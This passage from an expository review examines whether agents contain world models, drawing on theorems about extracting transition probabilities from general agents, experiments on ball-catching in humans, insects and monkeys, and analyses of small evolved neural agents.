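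Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that someone who chose a different set of combinations would assign different beliefs. They see their work as part of an effort to formalise Dennett's intentional stance, and a philosopher who accepts Dennett's account of belief could welcome the theorem. The theorem would not support Fodor's view, because it doesn't require the inner states to be built in any particular way.

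### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues require much more of the agent and derive a more definite model. Their world has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and a complete list of these probabilities would let someone simulate the world. They define a "world model" as an approximation to this list, so theirs is a predictive model.

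The agent receives goals as well as observations. The simplest goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of n such sub-goals, and a goal can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 per cent of the time.

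The proof shows how to recover the transition probabilities from such an agent by watching which alternative it picks. Suppose a batting robot repeatedly faces the same pitch and hits it with probability 0.7 when it swings. The engineer doesn't know this number and can't look inside the robot, but can give it goals of the form "either raise your left arm now and then hit at most k of the next ten pitches, or raise your right arm now and then hit more than k of them." The robot has to swing at every pitch in either case, so its only real choice is which alternative to pursue.

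With k = 6, the chance of more than six hits is 65 per cent, so a perfect agent raises its right arm. With k = 7, the chance of more than seven hits is 38 per cent, so it raises its left. The engineer sees the switch at 7, subtracts a half, divides by the ten tries and estimates P as 0.65. The robot would have switched at the same place for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten tries can't give a much more precise estimate. A less reliable agent makes the estimate less precise still. With δ = 0.5, the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8 and still meet its guarantee.

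In general, N tries require a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, and Theorem 1 bounds the error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ)))

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, the bound is 0.5 at n = 3, which any guess between 0 and 1 would satisfy. The bound falls to 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.05 at n = 201. For an agent with δ = 0.75, it is 0.1 at n = 201. So even an agent that often fails must reflect the world's probabilities accurately if it keeps its guarantee over long enough goals.

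The error bound is less informative for rare events. When P = 0.01, δ = 0 and n = 201, the bound is about as large as P itself, so the estimate could be zero. A robot could therefore meet the standard without having learned that one ball in a hundred takes a bad bounce.

The theorem holds however the agent was built or trained, and the agent's guarantee needs to cover only a small family of goals like those in the recipe. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents and present this as an answer to Brooks. But Brooks's robots had narrow jobs, so the theorem doesn't rule them out.

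To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The mean error was 0.171 for the least-trained agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the best-trained agents with goals of depth 200 or more. For the least-trained agents, raising the goal depth from 10 to 600 lowered the error only to 0.155, presumably because their choices contained little more information about the world.

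Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the theorem's bound useless, yet the estimates were still good on average. This is encouraging for the method but weaker evidence for the claim about model-free agents, because each agent learned a table of transition probabilities and planned with it. The extraction algorithm had no access to the table, but the agents were already known to contain a model.

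### Agents that look only one step ahead

At n = 1 the bound in Theorem 1 is infinite. This could mean that short-sighted agents don't need a model, or only that the proof doesn't cover them. Richens and colleagues settle the question with Theorem 2, which concerns an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "the next state must be one of these", with no guarantee about anything later. They prove that the agent's policy doesn't narrow the range of any transition probability, so each could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

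The proof uses the fact that such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead from each state to each set of target states. If all actions in a world have the same effect, any list of choices is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An engineer who has only the list can therefore never rule out such a world.

Suppose a robot whose goal is to hit the next pitch chooses a wooden bat over a metal one. If the choice is optimal, an engineer can infer that the wooden bat is at least as likely to hit as the metal one, but not how likely either is to hit. The wooden bat might hit 90 per cent of the time and the metal one 20 per cent, both might hit half the time, or neither might ever hit. Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can even partly determine the probabilities. This is right about each probability taken by itself, but the robot's choices still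 provide a ranking.

Longer goals reveal more because they can make an agent choose between outcomes such as "more than seven hits in ten" and "seven or fewer", and the better choice depends on how likely a hit is. A goal about the next state only requires the agent to compare actions. Theorem 2 shows that a short-sighted agent can behave optimally without the whole list of probabilities, and that nobody could recover the list from its behaviour. Such an agent might still have learned the list and use it only to look one step ahead.

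Neither theorem quite covers the batting robots. Each robot has a single goal, so the engineer has no family of bets to offer it and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. The goal isn't quite immediate either, since the bat takes 0.15 s to come round. But the reactive controller shows that one narrow task doesn't require a predictive model of the ball. An engineer who knew that the controller always hits steady balls could work out from its threshold how long the bat takes to come round, which is one fact about how the world changes. The engineer couldn't learn from its policy how a ball bounces or where it goes after a hit.

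Suppose a robot accepted instructions such as "hit two balls to the left, let the third bounce, catch it and roll it back", and did nearly as well as possible at all such sequences. If we divide the field into a finite number of states, Theorem 1 applies, and we can recover the odds on each bounce from the robot's choices to within the theorem's bound. The bound is zero for steps with only one possible result. A designer who wants a guarantee that a network contains a predictive model should therefore look at how many long goals it can handle, since a batting score, however high, doesn't guarantee this.

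### Randomness, hidden states and changed conditions

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the result requires δ below ½, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two sides of every bet would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, it is about 0.18 at n = 51 and 0.07 at n = 201, compared with 0.1 and 0.05 for the deterministic agent.

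The goals Cifuentes needs are also simpler. Theorem 1 relies on alternatives such as "at most 12 hits in 25 tries", which covers nearly 17 million different sequences of hits and misses. Cifuentes offers a choice between just two sequences at a time, one all hits and the other all misses, much as Richens and colleagues did in their experiment. If the chance of a hit, P, is 0.7, a perfect agent would bet on three hits in a row over one miss, but on one miss over four hits in a row. Those two choices alone place P between 0.68 and 0.72.

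The extension to hidden states is surprising because it covers an agent that can see nothing. The goals concern the real state of the world, and a blindfolded robot can do as well as possible at them by moving at random until it happens to be in the right state, any number of times, though it may never know that it has achieved a goal. It has to think only at the start, when it picks the more likely side of the bet. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking a long time might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes need not know the world's probabilities.

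This gap is important for a robot that has to track a ball. The blindfolded robot's policy contains the probabilities of what a ball will do next, but the robot has no estimate of where any ball is now. The theorem shows that a successful controller must contain a predictive model in the sense of a list of probabilities, but not that it must track a hidden object, which is what placing a screen in front of the ball is meant to test.

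In an earlier paper, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied changed conditions instead of new goals. They showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which includes what influences what. Richens and colleagues point out that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose a ball whistles in flight, at a higher pitch the faster it goes. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the speed causes the whistle or the whistle causes the speed, so an agent can plan well without knowing which is true. If someone then fits a cover that silences the ball, only an agent with the right causal model can work out that the ball will come just as fast.

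### What "contains" means

Richens and colleagues' results all concern information in the policy. They define an agent as containing a world model if someone could calculate the transition probabilities from its choices. They say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They add that a capable enough agent's activations must encode a world model too, since a network's activations determine its policy. This follows only in the sense that the reactive controller's ratio encodes the ball's distance when every pitch comes at 40 m/s. Showing that a network plans with what it encodes requires experiments on its activations.

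Unlike a representation, the extracted model also has to be close to the truth, because the theorem assumes an agent that succeeds in the real world. An agent with a false picture of the world would fail at some of the goals, so the theorem would no longer apply to it. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that instead assumes the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes, but the variant assumes that the agent has a model rather than proving it. The method can also fail to find an agent's model if the agent knows the world well but plans badly.

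A lookup table shows how little the theorem requires inside the agent. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For goals of 25 tries, the agent needs about 25 first moves for each combination, or 50,000 entries, plus a few hundred more for how to get from each state to each other state. Somebody who knew the probabilities could fill in the table and give it to a machine that only looks things up. The machine would do as well as possible at all the goals in the recipe, and an engineer could recover every probability to within the bound. The machine reads one entry at a time and no step in its working uses a probability, although the table arguably holds each one at the point in its row where the entries change from one first move to the other.

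## Experiments on people and animals that intercept moving objects

None of these theorems shows whether a person who catches a ball has a model of it, because catching is a single narrow task, so psychologists have tried to find out by experiment. Much of the argument concerns baseball outfielders, who start far from the batter and must run to where a fly ball lands. The obvious explanation is that they predict the landing point. In a version that *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* attributes to Saxberg, a fielder perceives the ball's initial speed and direction, uses them to simulate its flight internally, runs to the predicted spot and waits.

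### Running without a destination

The physicist Seville Chapman published an alternative in 1968. Take a ball that leaves the bat with horizontal speed u, meets no air resistance and comes back down to its starting height, which is also the fielder's eye level, after T seconds. Its height after t seconds is gt(T − t)/2. A fielder already standing at the landing point sees it at a horizontal distance of u(T − t). The tangent of the gaze angle α, measured up from the horizontal, is the height divided by the distance:

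tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] ÷ [u(T − t)] = gt/(2u)

The time left cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate throughout the flight. If the fielder stands anywhere else along the ball's line, the rate changes. The table gives the tangent for a ball with initial horizontal and upward speeds of 20 m/s each, which flies for 4.1 s and lands 82 m away.

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
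|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m too close to the batter | 0.292 | 0.645 | 1.367 |
| At the landing point | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.735 |
| 10 m too far back | 0.211 | 0.395 | 0.503 |

*Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* presents this as a control law. If the tangent of the ball's elevation angle is rising faster and faster, the ball will pass over the fielder, and if its rise is slowing, the ball will land in front of the fielder.

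A fielder who has to run can use the same signal by adjusting speed so that the tangent rises at a steady rate c. The horizontal distance between fielder and ball is the ball's height divided by the tangent, or g(T − t)/(2c), which reaches zero when the ball lands. The fielder who starts 10 m too far back can do this with c at 0.218 per second by running in at a constant 2.45 m/s, and arrives together with the ball. This fielder never computes where or when the ball will land, and couldn't work out either from the tangent alone.

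The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised a simpler version, the gaze heuristic, in which the fielder runs so as to keep the gaze angle constant once the ball is descending. Both versions work because they keep the gaze angle above horizontal. A ball that has dropped to eye level would be seen at horizontal unless it had reached the fielder's eyes. This holds even if the ball's path isn't a parabola. A fielder who follows either rule is a reactive controller, since a few moments of recent input are enough to tell how the angle is changing.

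In 1996, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards for balls fired from a machine. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent of their gaze's elevation angle close to zero, and they reached the landing place with the ball, not before it. This counts against the view of Chodosh and colleagues, described in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, that fielders predict the landing place, run there at full speed and wait.

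Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed in 1995 that fielders chasing a ball hit to one side run so that the ball's image climbs in a straight line. This keeps the tangent of the gaze angle proportional to the tangent of the sideways angle between the ball and the batter. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) also cite evidence that fielders cancel optical acceleration, as Chapman's rule requires, even for pop-ups, whose paths can be far from parabolic.

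On an ordinary fly ball, the prediction theory and both optical theories imply similar running paths. *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) tested the theories against each other by altering the ball's flight. Eight baseball and four softball players wore headsets and chased virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths, around a room 40 feet square (Brown University, 2010). The players ran forwards or backwards to cancel the optical acceleration, as Chapman's rule requires. Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

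An impossible path is a good test of whether a fielder predicts once, from the ball's initial speed and angle, because a fielder who does will run to the wrong place, but it is a weaker test of whether a fielder keeps revising the prediction, since that fielder would also respond to the ball's strange movement. Separately, Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009) pointed out in *Catching fly balls* that earlier tests of Chapman's rule had ignored the fielder's own acceleration and the delay between seeing and moving.

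Fielders also have to judge whether they can reach a ball at all, which Chapman's rule doesn't cover. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) considered extending the rule to include the fielder's top speed and acceleration, and concluded that people don't make the judgement that way. Fielders may therefore have information about a ball's flight that they don't use to steer their run.

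### Changing gravity

A fielder who predicts needs a value for gravity, but one who cancels optical acceleration doesn't. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, based an experiment on this difference. In their predictive model, the fielder finds the ball's distance as the one-camera robot does, as s/θ, where s is the ball's known width and θ its visual angle. At the start of the flight, multiplying that distance by the rate at which the gaze angle rises, γ̇, gives the ball's upward speed. A ball that goes up at speed w comes down after 2w/g, so the flight time is

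T = 2sγ̇/(gθ)

A soccer ball 0.22 m wide, launched from 40 m away, spans 0.0055 radians. If the gaze angle rises at 0.429 radians per second, the formula gives a flight time of 3.5 s. If gravity were 10 per cent stronger, the ball would have to go up faster to stay in the air that long, and a fielder who still assumed Earth's gravity would predict a flight time of 3.85 s.

Eleven people chased virtual balls that came down 3 m from where they started. Gravity and the ball's width were each set to normal, 10 per cent above normal or 10 per cent below. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it was back at eye height. Under stronger gravity, they veered further from the ball's path and pressed later, as if they had overestimated the time left. Aguado and López-Moliner couldn't reproduce these paths with a controller that cancels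 optical acceleration, even with extra adjustable parameters. Their predictive controller fitted the paths best when it used an average of Earth's gravity and the simulated gravity, weighted 19 per cent to 81 per cent. For the button presses, made with the ball out of sight, the best weighting was closer to equal.

The two controllers behave almost identically under normal gravity, so Fink and colleagues' players could have been predicting. But the evidence for the predictive model is mixed. Its formula makes flight time proportional to the ball's width, and width affected the button presses as the model implies but had little if any effect on the running paths.

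The formula needs only the current image and two constants, so a fielder could recompute the prediction at every moment without storing any estimate of the ball. Psychologists would call this fielder predictive, but it would still be a reactive controller. The fielder needs memory only for the last tenth of the flight, when the ball is out of view for about a third of a second, and a countdown would be enough memory to time the button press.

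Joseph McIntyre and colleagues reported in 2001 on astronauts who caught a ball in orbit, where it moved towards them at constant speed. The astronauts began their movements too early, as though the ball would speed up as it does on Earth. The reactive controller made the opposite error with the falling ball and was 17 ms late.

McIntyre and colleagues concluded that the brain has an internal model of gravity. The astronauts' early movements show that they relied on an assumption about gravity, but not what form it took. People who had learned on Earth to move a little sooner for balls from above would make the same mistake, and their assumption would be tacit. But moving sooner by a fixed amount is right for only one launch speed, so comparing the errors at several speeds can help to distinguish a habit from a calculation.

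### Hitting a pitch

A batter has far less time than an outfielder. A pitch released 17 m away at 40 m/s arrives in 0.425 s. If the swing takes 0.15 s and the batter needs 0.2 s to respond to what they see, only the first 0.075 s of the flight can influence the start of the swing.

A batter can still use the time-to-contact rule despite the delay by acting on a larger ratio. Height is a bigger problem. A level pitch at 40 m/s drops 0.89 m on its way to the plate, and one at 35 m/s drops 1.16 m. A batter who expects the faster pitch and gets the slower one will swing about 27 cm too high.

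Rob Gray (2002) found errors of this sort when college players swung at simulated pitches. When pitch speed varied, they misjudged height in predictable ways, and their accuracy depended on the preceding pitches and on the count of balls and strikes. A rule that uses only the image of the approaching ball can't explain an effect of the count. The batter has a stored expectation about the pitch before the ball is in the air. But this expectation is about what kind of pitch is likely, and a batter could have it without keeping track of where the ball is.

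Michael Land and Peter McLeod (2000) recorded cricket batsmen's eye movements and found that they watched the ball's release, then jumped their gaze ahead to where it would bounce and waited for it there. Better batsmen made the jump sooner. The ball has not reached that place yet, so the eyes must be going to a predicted position. The prediction could come from a running estimate of the ball's position and speed, or from a learned link between its first few degrees of movement and a spot on the ground. *Are predictive saccades linked to the processing of peripheral information?*, which studied such jumps with a slower ball and no bounce, leaves to future work the question of whether a memory of the ball's velocity guides them.

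### The case against a model

Huaiyong Zhao and William Warren reviewed the evidence on walking and reaching in 2015 and argued that current visual information is necessary and sufficient for normal performance, while an internal world model is neither. They think that people fall back on weaker, situation-specific strategies when this information is missing. They might explain the astronauts' early catches the same way.

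In *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target* (Zhao, 2015), people walked to intercept a target that changed speed along the way, and they learned to adjust their heading before the change. After the change, they steered to suit the target's movement if they could see it, but turned by a constant angle if it was hidden. People with an up-to-date estimate of the target's position should have been able to adjust the turn, so these participants seem to have learned a movement rather than a model of the target.

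Boris Belousov and colleagues (2016) argued that the two sides are partly describing the same thing. They treated catching as an optimal control problem, in which a catcher with noisy vision and slow reactions must find the best way to run. When the catcher has enough time to keep watching the ball, the optimal policy looks like the known heuristics, including Chapman's. When reactions are slow compared with the flight, it looks predictive. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives a similar range of behaviour exactly, for a target moving at constant velocity. An agent that is not penalized for being far from the target along the way does best by heading straight for the meeting point. Adding a penalty for distance makes the best path more like a chase.

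A running path that fits a heuristic is poor evidence of whether the runner has a model, because a runner with a perfect model might choose the same path as one who follows the heuristic without a model.

### Dragonflies and predatory flies

A hunting insect can aim ahead of its prey without predicting anything. If a predator keeps seeing its prey in the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. The predator can get onto such a course by turning at some multiple of the rate at which its line of sight to the prey turns. When prey 0.5 m away crosses at 1 m/s, the line of sight turns at 2 radians per second. A predator with a multiple of three turns at 6 radians per second, and it stops turning when the line of sight does. Engineers use this rule, called proportional navigation, to guide missiles. In 2018, Samuel Fabian and colleagues found that the rule, with a short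 delay between seeing and turning, reproduced the attack paths of two species of predatory fly.

Matteo Mischiati and colleagues (2015) found evidence of prediction in dragonflies by measuring the movements of the head and body separately. A dragonfly's body turns sharply during an attack, which would sweep the prey's image across its eyes if the head turned with it. The head moved to keep the image steady, with too little delay to be reacting to the image's movement. They concluded that the dragonfly predicts both the effects of its own movements and the motion of its prey. When the prey moved unexpectedly, the dragonfly had to react to what it saw.

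This is stronger evidence than a flight path, because an animal that compensates too early to be reacting to what it sees must be using something besides the current image. But part of what the dragonfly predicts is its own movement. An insect that cancelled only its own rotation would not need to represent the prey, so the claim that the dragonfly does so depends on its head also keeping up with the prey's own steady drift.

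### Monkeys, people and a hidden ball

The robots in the batting example only had to choose when to swing, so a countdown could handle a hidden ball. A ball that can arrive at many different heights is a harder test. Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, based such a test on the video game Pong. A ball crossed a screen from left to right at constant speed, sometimes bouncing once off the top or bottom, and the player moved a paddle along the right-hand edge to meet it. A rectangle covered the last part of the path. On average, the ball was visible for 1.24 s and then hidden for 0.9 s.

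Rajalingham and colleagues chose the task because a player can succeed at it in either of two ways. The player could track the ball mentally from moment to moment. Or, because the visible part of the path determines where the ball will end up, the player could go straight from what they saw to a final height, with no idea where the ball was in between.

Twelve people and two monkeys played the game with the same 200 ball paths. The monkeys learned it without the rectangle and did well in their first session with it. They had practised on 50 of the paths, and they did just as well on their first attempt at each of the other 150. They can't have memorised a response to every path, but they could have learned a general rule linking the visible part of a path to the ball's final height.

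For each of the 200 paths, Rajalingham and colleagues calculated how far too high or too low the paddle ended up on average. They correlated these errors between groups of players, correcting for noise. The correlation was 0.95 between two groups of people and 0.89 between monkeys and people. The two species tended to miss the same balls in the same direction, and a simple formula based on the ball's starting position and velocity didn't account for the pattern.

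To find out which method produces such errors, Rajalingham and colleagues trained several hundred small recurrent neural networks on the game. A recurrent network's activations at each step depend on its previous activations as well as its input, so it can retain information about a ball that is no longer visible. They trained every network to output the final paddle height. They also trained some to output the ball's position at each step, either only while it was visible or also while it was behind the rectangle. None of the networks were trained on the behavior of people or monkeys.

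The networks that had learned only to intercept could play the game, so the task doesn't force a network to track the ball. How well a network played was almost unrelated to how closely its errors resembled people's (R² = 0.01). Rajalingham and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple function that takes a network's activations as input, to estimate the position of the hidden ball. The more accurate the probe was for a network, the more closely that network's errors resembled those of people and monkeys. The probe's accuracy explained 36 per cent of the variation in resemblance to people and 39 per cent of the variation in resemblance to monkeys.

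The tracking networks might have resembled primates only because their activations changed slowly and smoothly. A ball moves smoothly, so a network that tracks it will tend to have such activations, and perhaps primate brains work that way too. To test this, Rajalingham and colleagues trained another set of networks to intercept the ball with slow, smooth activations but no tracking. These networks' errors resembled people's more than the ordinary interception networks' errors did, but less than those of the networks trained to track the hidden ball. The tracking networks also carried more readable information about the ball's velocity during the hidden period, although they were trained to track only its position. A network needs something like velocity to update the position of a hidden ball, as the modelling controller does when it computes z − vt.

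People and monkeys missed by more when the ball moved further up or down behind the rectangle. They would be expected to make such errors if they tracked the ball with a noisy estimate biased towards the last height they had seen, but they might make similar errors if they guessed the final height directly with the same bias. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, so the next step was to record from the monkeys' brains.

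Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, recorded 1,889 neurons in this region, near the top of the frontal lobe, as two monkeys played 79 of the paths. The region is active in tasks that involve timing. A single probe with fixed weights could read the ball's position both when it was visible and when it was hidden. Its readings correlated with the ball's true horizontal position at 0.97 and its vertical position at 0.83. The vertical result is more impressive because elapsed time alone doesn't indicate whether the ball is going up or down. It would predict much of the horizontal position, since the ball always moves to the right, just as the countdown does in the batting robot.

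The monkeys were also free to move their eyes, and their gaze ended up close to the hidden ball. The brain activity might have reflected where their eyes were pointing or how the hand was moving, rather than the ball's position. When Rajalingham and colleagues controlled for eye movements, hand movements and elapsed time, the correlations with the ball's position stayed above 0.6. They still suggest repeating the experiment with the monkeys' gaze held fixed. Until someone does, it is possible that eye position stores some of the information about where the ball is, as the egg timer on the table stored information for the robot without a memory.

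They also compared the recordings with the networks from the earlier experiment, which were trained before any neurons were recorded. For each network, they tested whether pairs of moments that produced similar activations also produced similar brain activity. The networks trained to track the hidden ball matched the monkeys best. The probe's accuracy explained 52 per cent of the variation in this match across all the networks and 31 per cent among those trained only to intercept, so the result isn't just a side effect of the extra training target. More monkey-like play doesn't explain the tracking networks' closer match either, because the size of their misses was less like the monkeys'. The monkeys missed by an average of 0.84 and 1.02 degrees of visual angle, the networks trained only to intercept by 1.72, and the two kinds trained to track the hidden ball by 2.02 and 2.25.

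About a quarter of a second after the ball started moving, long before it disappeared, the probe could read the ball's approximate final position from the monkeys' brain activity. None of the networks showed this early signal. The probe's errors at this stage correlated with the monkeys' own errors on the same paths. The monkeys may make a quick guess at the final height and then refine it by tracking the ball, in which case they use both of the methods the experiment was designed to distinguish. Rajalingham and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation, partly because much of the early signal could come from the ball's initial position and velocity.

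They are right to be cautious, and some of the same caution applies to the tracking signal. Rajalingham and colleagues showed that a simple probe can read the hidden ball's position from activity in the monkeys' frontal cortex, and that networks with the same kind of information make mistakes similar to the monkeys'. But because they recorded the activity without altering it, they did not show that the monkeys use this information to move the paddle.

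## Small artificial agents that can be inspected completely

The monkey recordings covered a tiny fraction of each brain. An artificial agent can play a similar game with 14 neurons. A researcher can record all of them, read the strength of every connection and cut any connection mid-trial. If such an agent sorts objects into two categories, a researcher should be able to find out whether anything inside it represents the category.

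### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer analysed an agent from experiments he had published in 1996. The agent has a round body 30 units wide and slides left and right while an object falls towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its eye is a fan of seven rays spread over 30 degrees. Each ray that hits the object excites its own sensory neuron, more strongly the nearer the object is. The sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which feed one another and drive two motor neurons that push the agent in opposite directions.

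Each neuron has a state s that follows the equation

τ ds/dt = −s + total weighted input

where τ is the neuron's time constant. If the input suddenly changes, s drifts towards its new value, and the larger τ is, the longer this takes. The neurons therefore keep a trace of what the agent saw a moment ago.

A genetic algorithm, rather than Beer, set the connection strengths and time constants. It varied them over many generations and favoured the networks that scored best on 24 falling objects. A network scored higher the closer its agent finished to directly beneath a circle, and the further its agent finished from a diamond. The score didn't depend on how the network told the shapes apart. Seven of the 14 runs produced agents that averaged over 90 per cent, and the best agent scored 97 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

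This agent centres the object in its view and then sweeps from side to side beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stops. If it is a diamond, the agent pauses where it would have turned back and then moves away.

Beer tested the agent much as a psychologist would test a person. He found that it tells the circle from the diamond mainly by width. The circle is 30 units wide and the diamond 42.4, and the agent switched from catching to avoiding at about 33 units for diamonds, ellipses, wedges and flat lines alike, so it will catch a narrow diamond. Beer also swapped one shape for the other during the fall. A swap at one point could have no effect while a later swap changed the outcome, which would not happen if the agent decided at a particular moment. The choice became stable only when the agent had almost finished acting on it. When Beer held the objects still,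 the agent centred the circle and avoided the diamond at a height of 75 units, but did the opposite at 50.

To explain this, Beer calculated the speed the agent would settle at if an object were held at each point in its view. At some points the agent would move towards the object, at others away from it, and in one central region it would stop. The agent sweeps back and forth because its neurons respond slowly, which makes it overshoot. By the time a circle enters the central region, the overshoot has shrunk enough for the agent to stop there. A diamond is wider, so it crosses more of the rays. This enlarges the regions where the agent moves away, and it turns away before it can stop.

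This account led Beer to the surprising prediction that the agent would also catch diamonds much wider than any it had encountered, in two separate ranges of width. The agent caught diamonds from about 48 to 54 units wide and again from about 59, close to the widths Beer had calculated. Beer also used the account to identify one connection between two interneurons that ends the last sweep. When Beer cut this connection at the right moment, the agent avoided circles that it would otherwise have caught.

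Beer found no circle detector or corner detector, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons represented width. The interneurons were active at several points in a trial, for both circles and diamonds. He concluded that the network doesn't really know the difference between the shapes, and that the distinction arises only as the network, the body and the falling object interact. In a commentary, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Andy Clark called the analysis a tour de force and noted that the behaviour seems, on the surface, to suit a more traditional explanation.

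The evidence against a variable for the category is strong, but it doesn't rule out other representations in the agent. Two of the interneurons respond mainly to objects on their own side and two to objects on the other side, and these signals drive the motor neurons that steer the agent. By the standard that Bechtel applied to the Watt governor, the signals might represent roughly where the object is. The object also never leaves the agent's view, so the agent has little need for an internal stand-in for it. Beer saw some truth in this criticism. He left open whether other agents that evolved for the same task work the same way.

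In a task from Beer's later work with Paul Williams, two objects of different sizes fall one after the other, and the agent must catch the second only if it is smaller than the first, which has gone by then. *Information Dynamics of Evolved Agents* (Williams and Beer, 2010) applied information theory to such agents, which makes it possible to trace where information about size goes before the agent acts. According to the announcement of Beer's talk *information and dynamics in brain body environment systems* at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, both largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies evolved. An embodied agent could, for instance, move further to one side after a larger object and use its own position as a record of the object's size, much as the robot without a memory used an egg timer.

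### Information that the sensors don't supply

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, wanted a number for how much an agent represents. They reasoned that a camera's internal states match the scene perfectly but only repeat what comes through the lens, so they counted only what the inner states add to the sensors. If E is the state of the world, S the state of the sensors and M the agent's inner state, their measure is

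R = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

where H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the world, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the sensor readings, and H(E|S,M) is what remains for someone who also knows the inner state.

Suppose a ball is equally likely to come from the left or the right, and a screen hides it half the time. When the ball is visible, the sensors show which side it came from, so memory adds no information. When it is hidden, the sensors don't show the side, and a memory cell that stored it adds one bit. R is the average of these two amounts, or 0.5 bits. If the cell is wrong one time in ten, R falls to 0.27 bits. R is zero for a controller whose inner states only copy its present sensor readings.

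A high R shows that the inner states help to identify the state of the world, but not what each of them stands for or whether the agent uses them. Suppose a faulty camera flips its image left to right at random, and a memory cell records whether the current image is flipped. Neither the cell nor the image alone indicates which side the ball is on, but together they give the side exactly. R is therefore a full bit, although the cell stands for the state of the camera and not for the ball.

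Marstaller and colleagues placed their agents in a grid 20 cells wide. Blocks two or four cells wide fell diagonally, and the agent had to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. It had four upward-looking sensors with a gap of two cells in the middle, so only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identified a block's size. With the other five, the agent had to compare sensor readings from different moments. Marstaller and colleagues say that no agent can do the task without memory.

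They evolved two kinds of network, neural networks and sets of logic gates that they call Markov brains, running each kind 200 times for 10,000 generations. To calculate R, they described the world in four bits that they chose themselves: whether any sensor was active, which side the block was on, its size and its direction.

R and performance rose on average in both kinds of network. In 18 of the 200 runs a Markov brain got all 80 test cases right, while the best neural network got 77. Among the final Markov brains, those with a higher R tended to perform better (rank correlation 0.55). Among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that neural networks of this kind find it harder to form memories. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with their hope that R will predict the success of any cognitive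 system.

Other measurements suggest that the Markov brains were using their memories. As the brains evolved, their next actions became harder to predict from their latest sensor readings alone. In both kinds of network, internal states also carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the present. An agent needs at least two steps to detect which way a block is moving.

The Markov brains are made of logic gates, so Marstaller and colleagues could write out one perfect player in full as eight formulas. Under one formula, node 6 will be on at the next step if node 4 is off now and either sensor 0 or node 6 is on. Node 6 is therefore a latch that sensor 0 switches on and that stays on until node 4 resets it. But no node simply represented "large block". Some nodes carried information about several of the four properties, and information about one property was usually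 spread over several nodes. Marstaller and colleagues call such designs epistemically opaque. Even when we can see every part of an agent and know how it works, we may not find a part that we can label with the category.

The findings of Beer and of Marstaller and colleagues are compatible, since only the block task required an agent to remember. They disagree about what "representation" should mean. Beer warned that if the word comes to mean only an inner state that correlates with something, the claim that minds use representations loses its force. R excludes correlations that merely repeat the sensors, but it still measures correlation.

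Rewarding agents for having such information is one way to test whether it helps. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) selected agents for a measure of information processing as well as for catching blocks, and reported that this boosted their evolution. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) used a version of the task in which the right choice depends on the block's direction as well as its size, which makes the task harder without memory.

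### A model that nobody trained to predict

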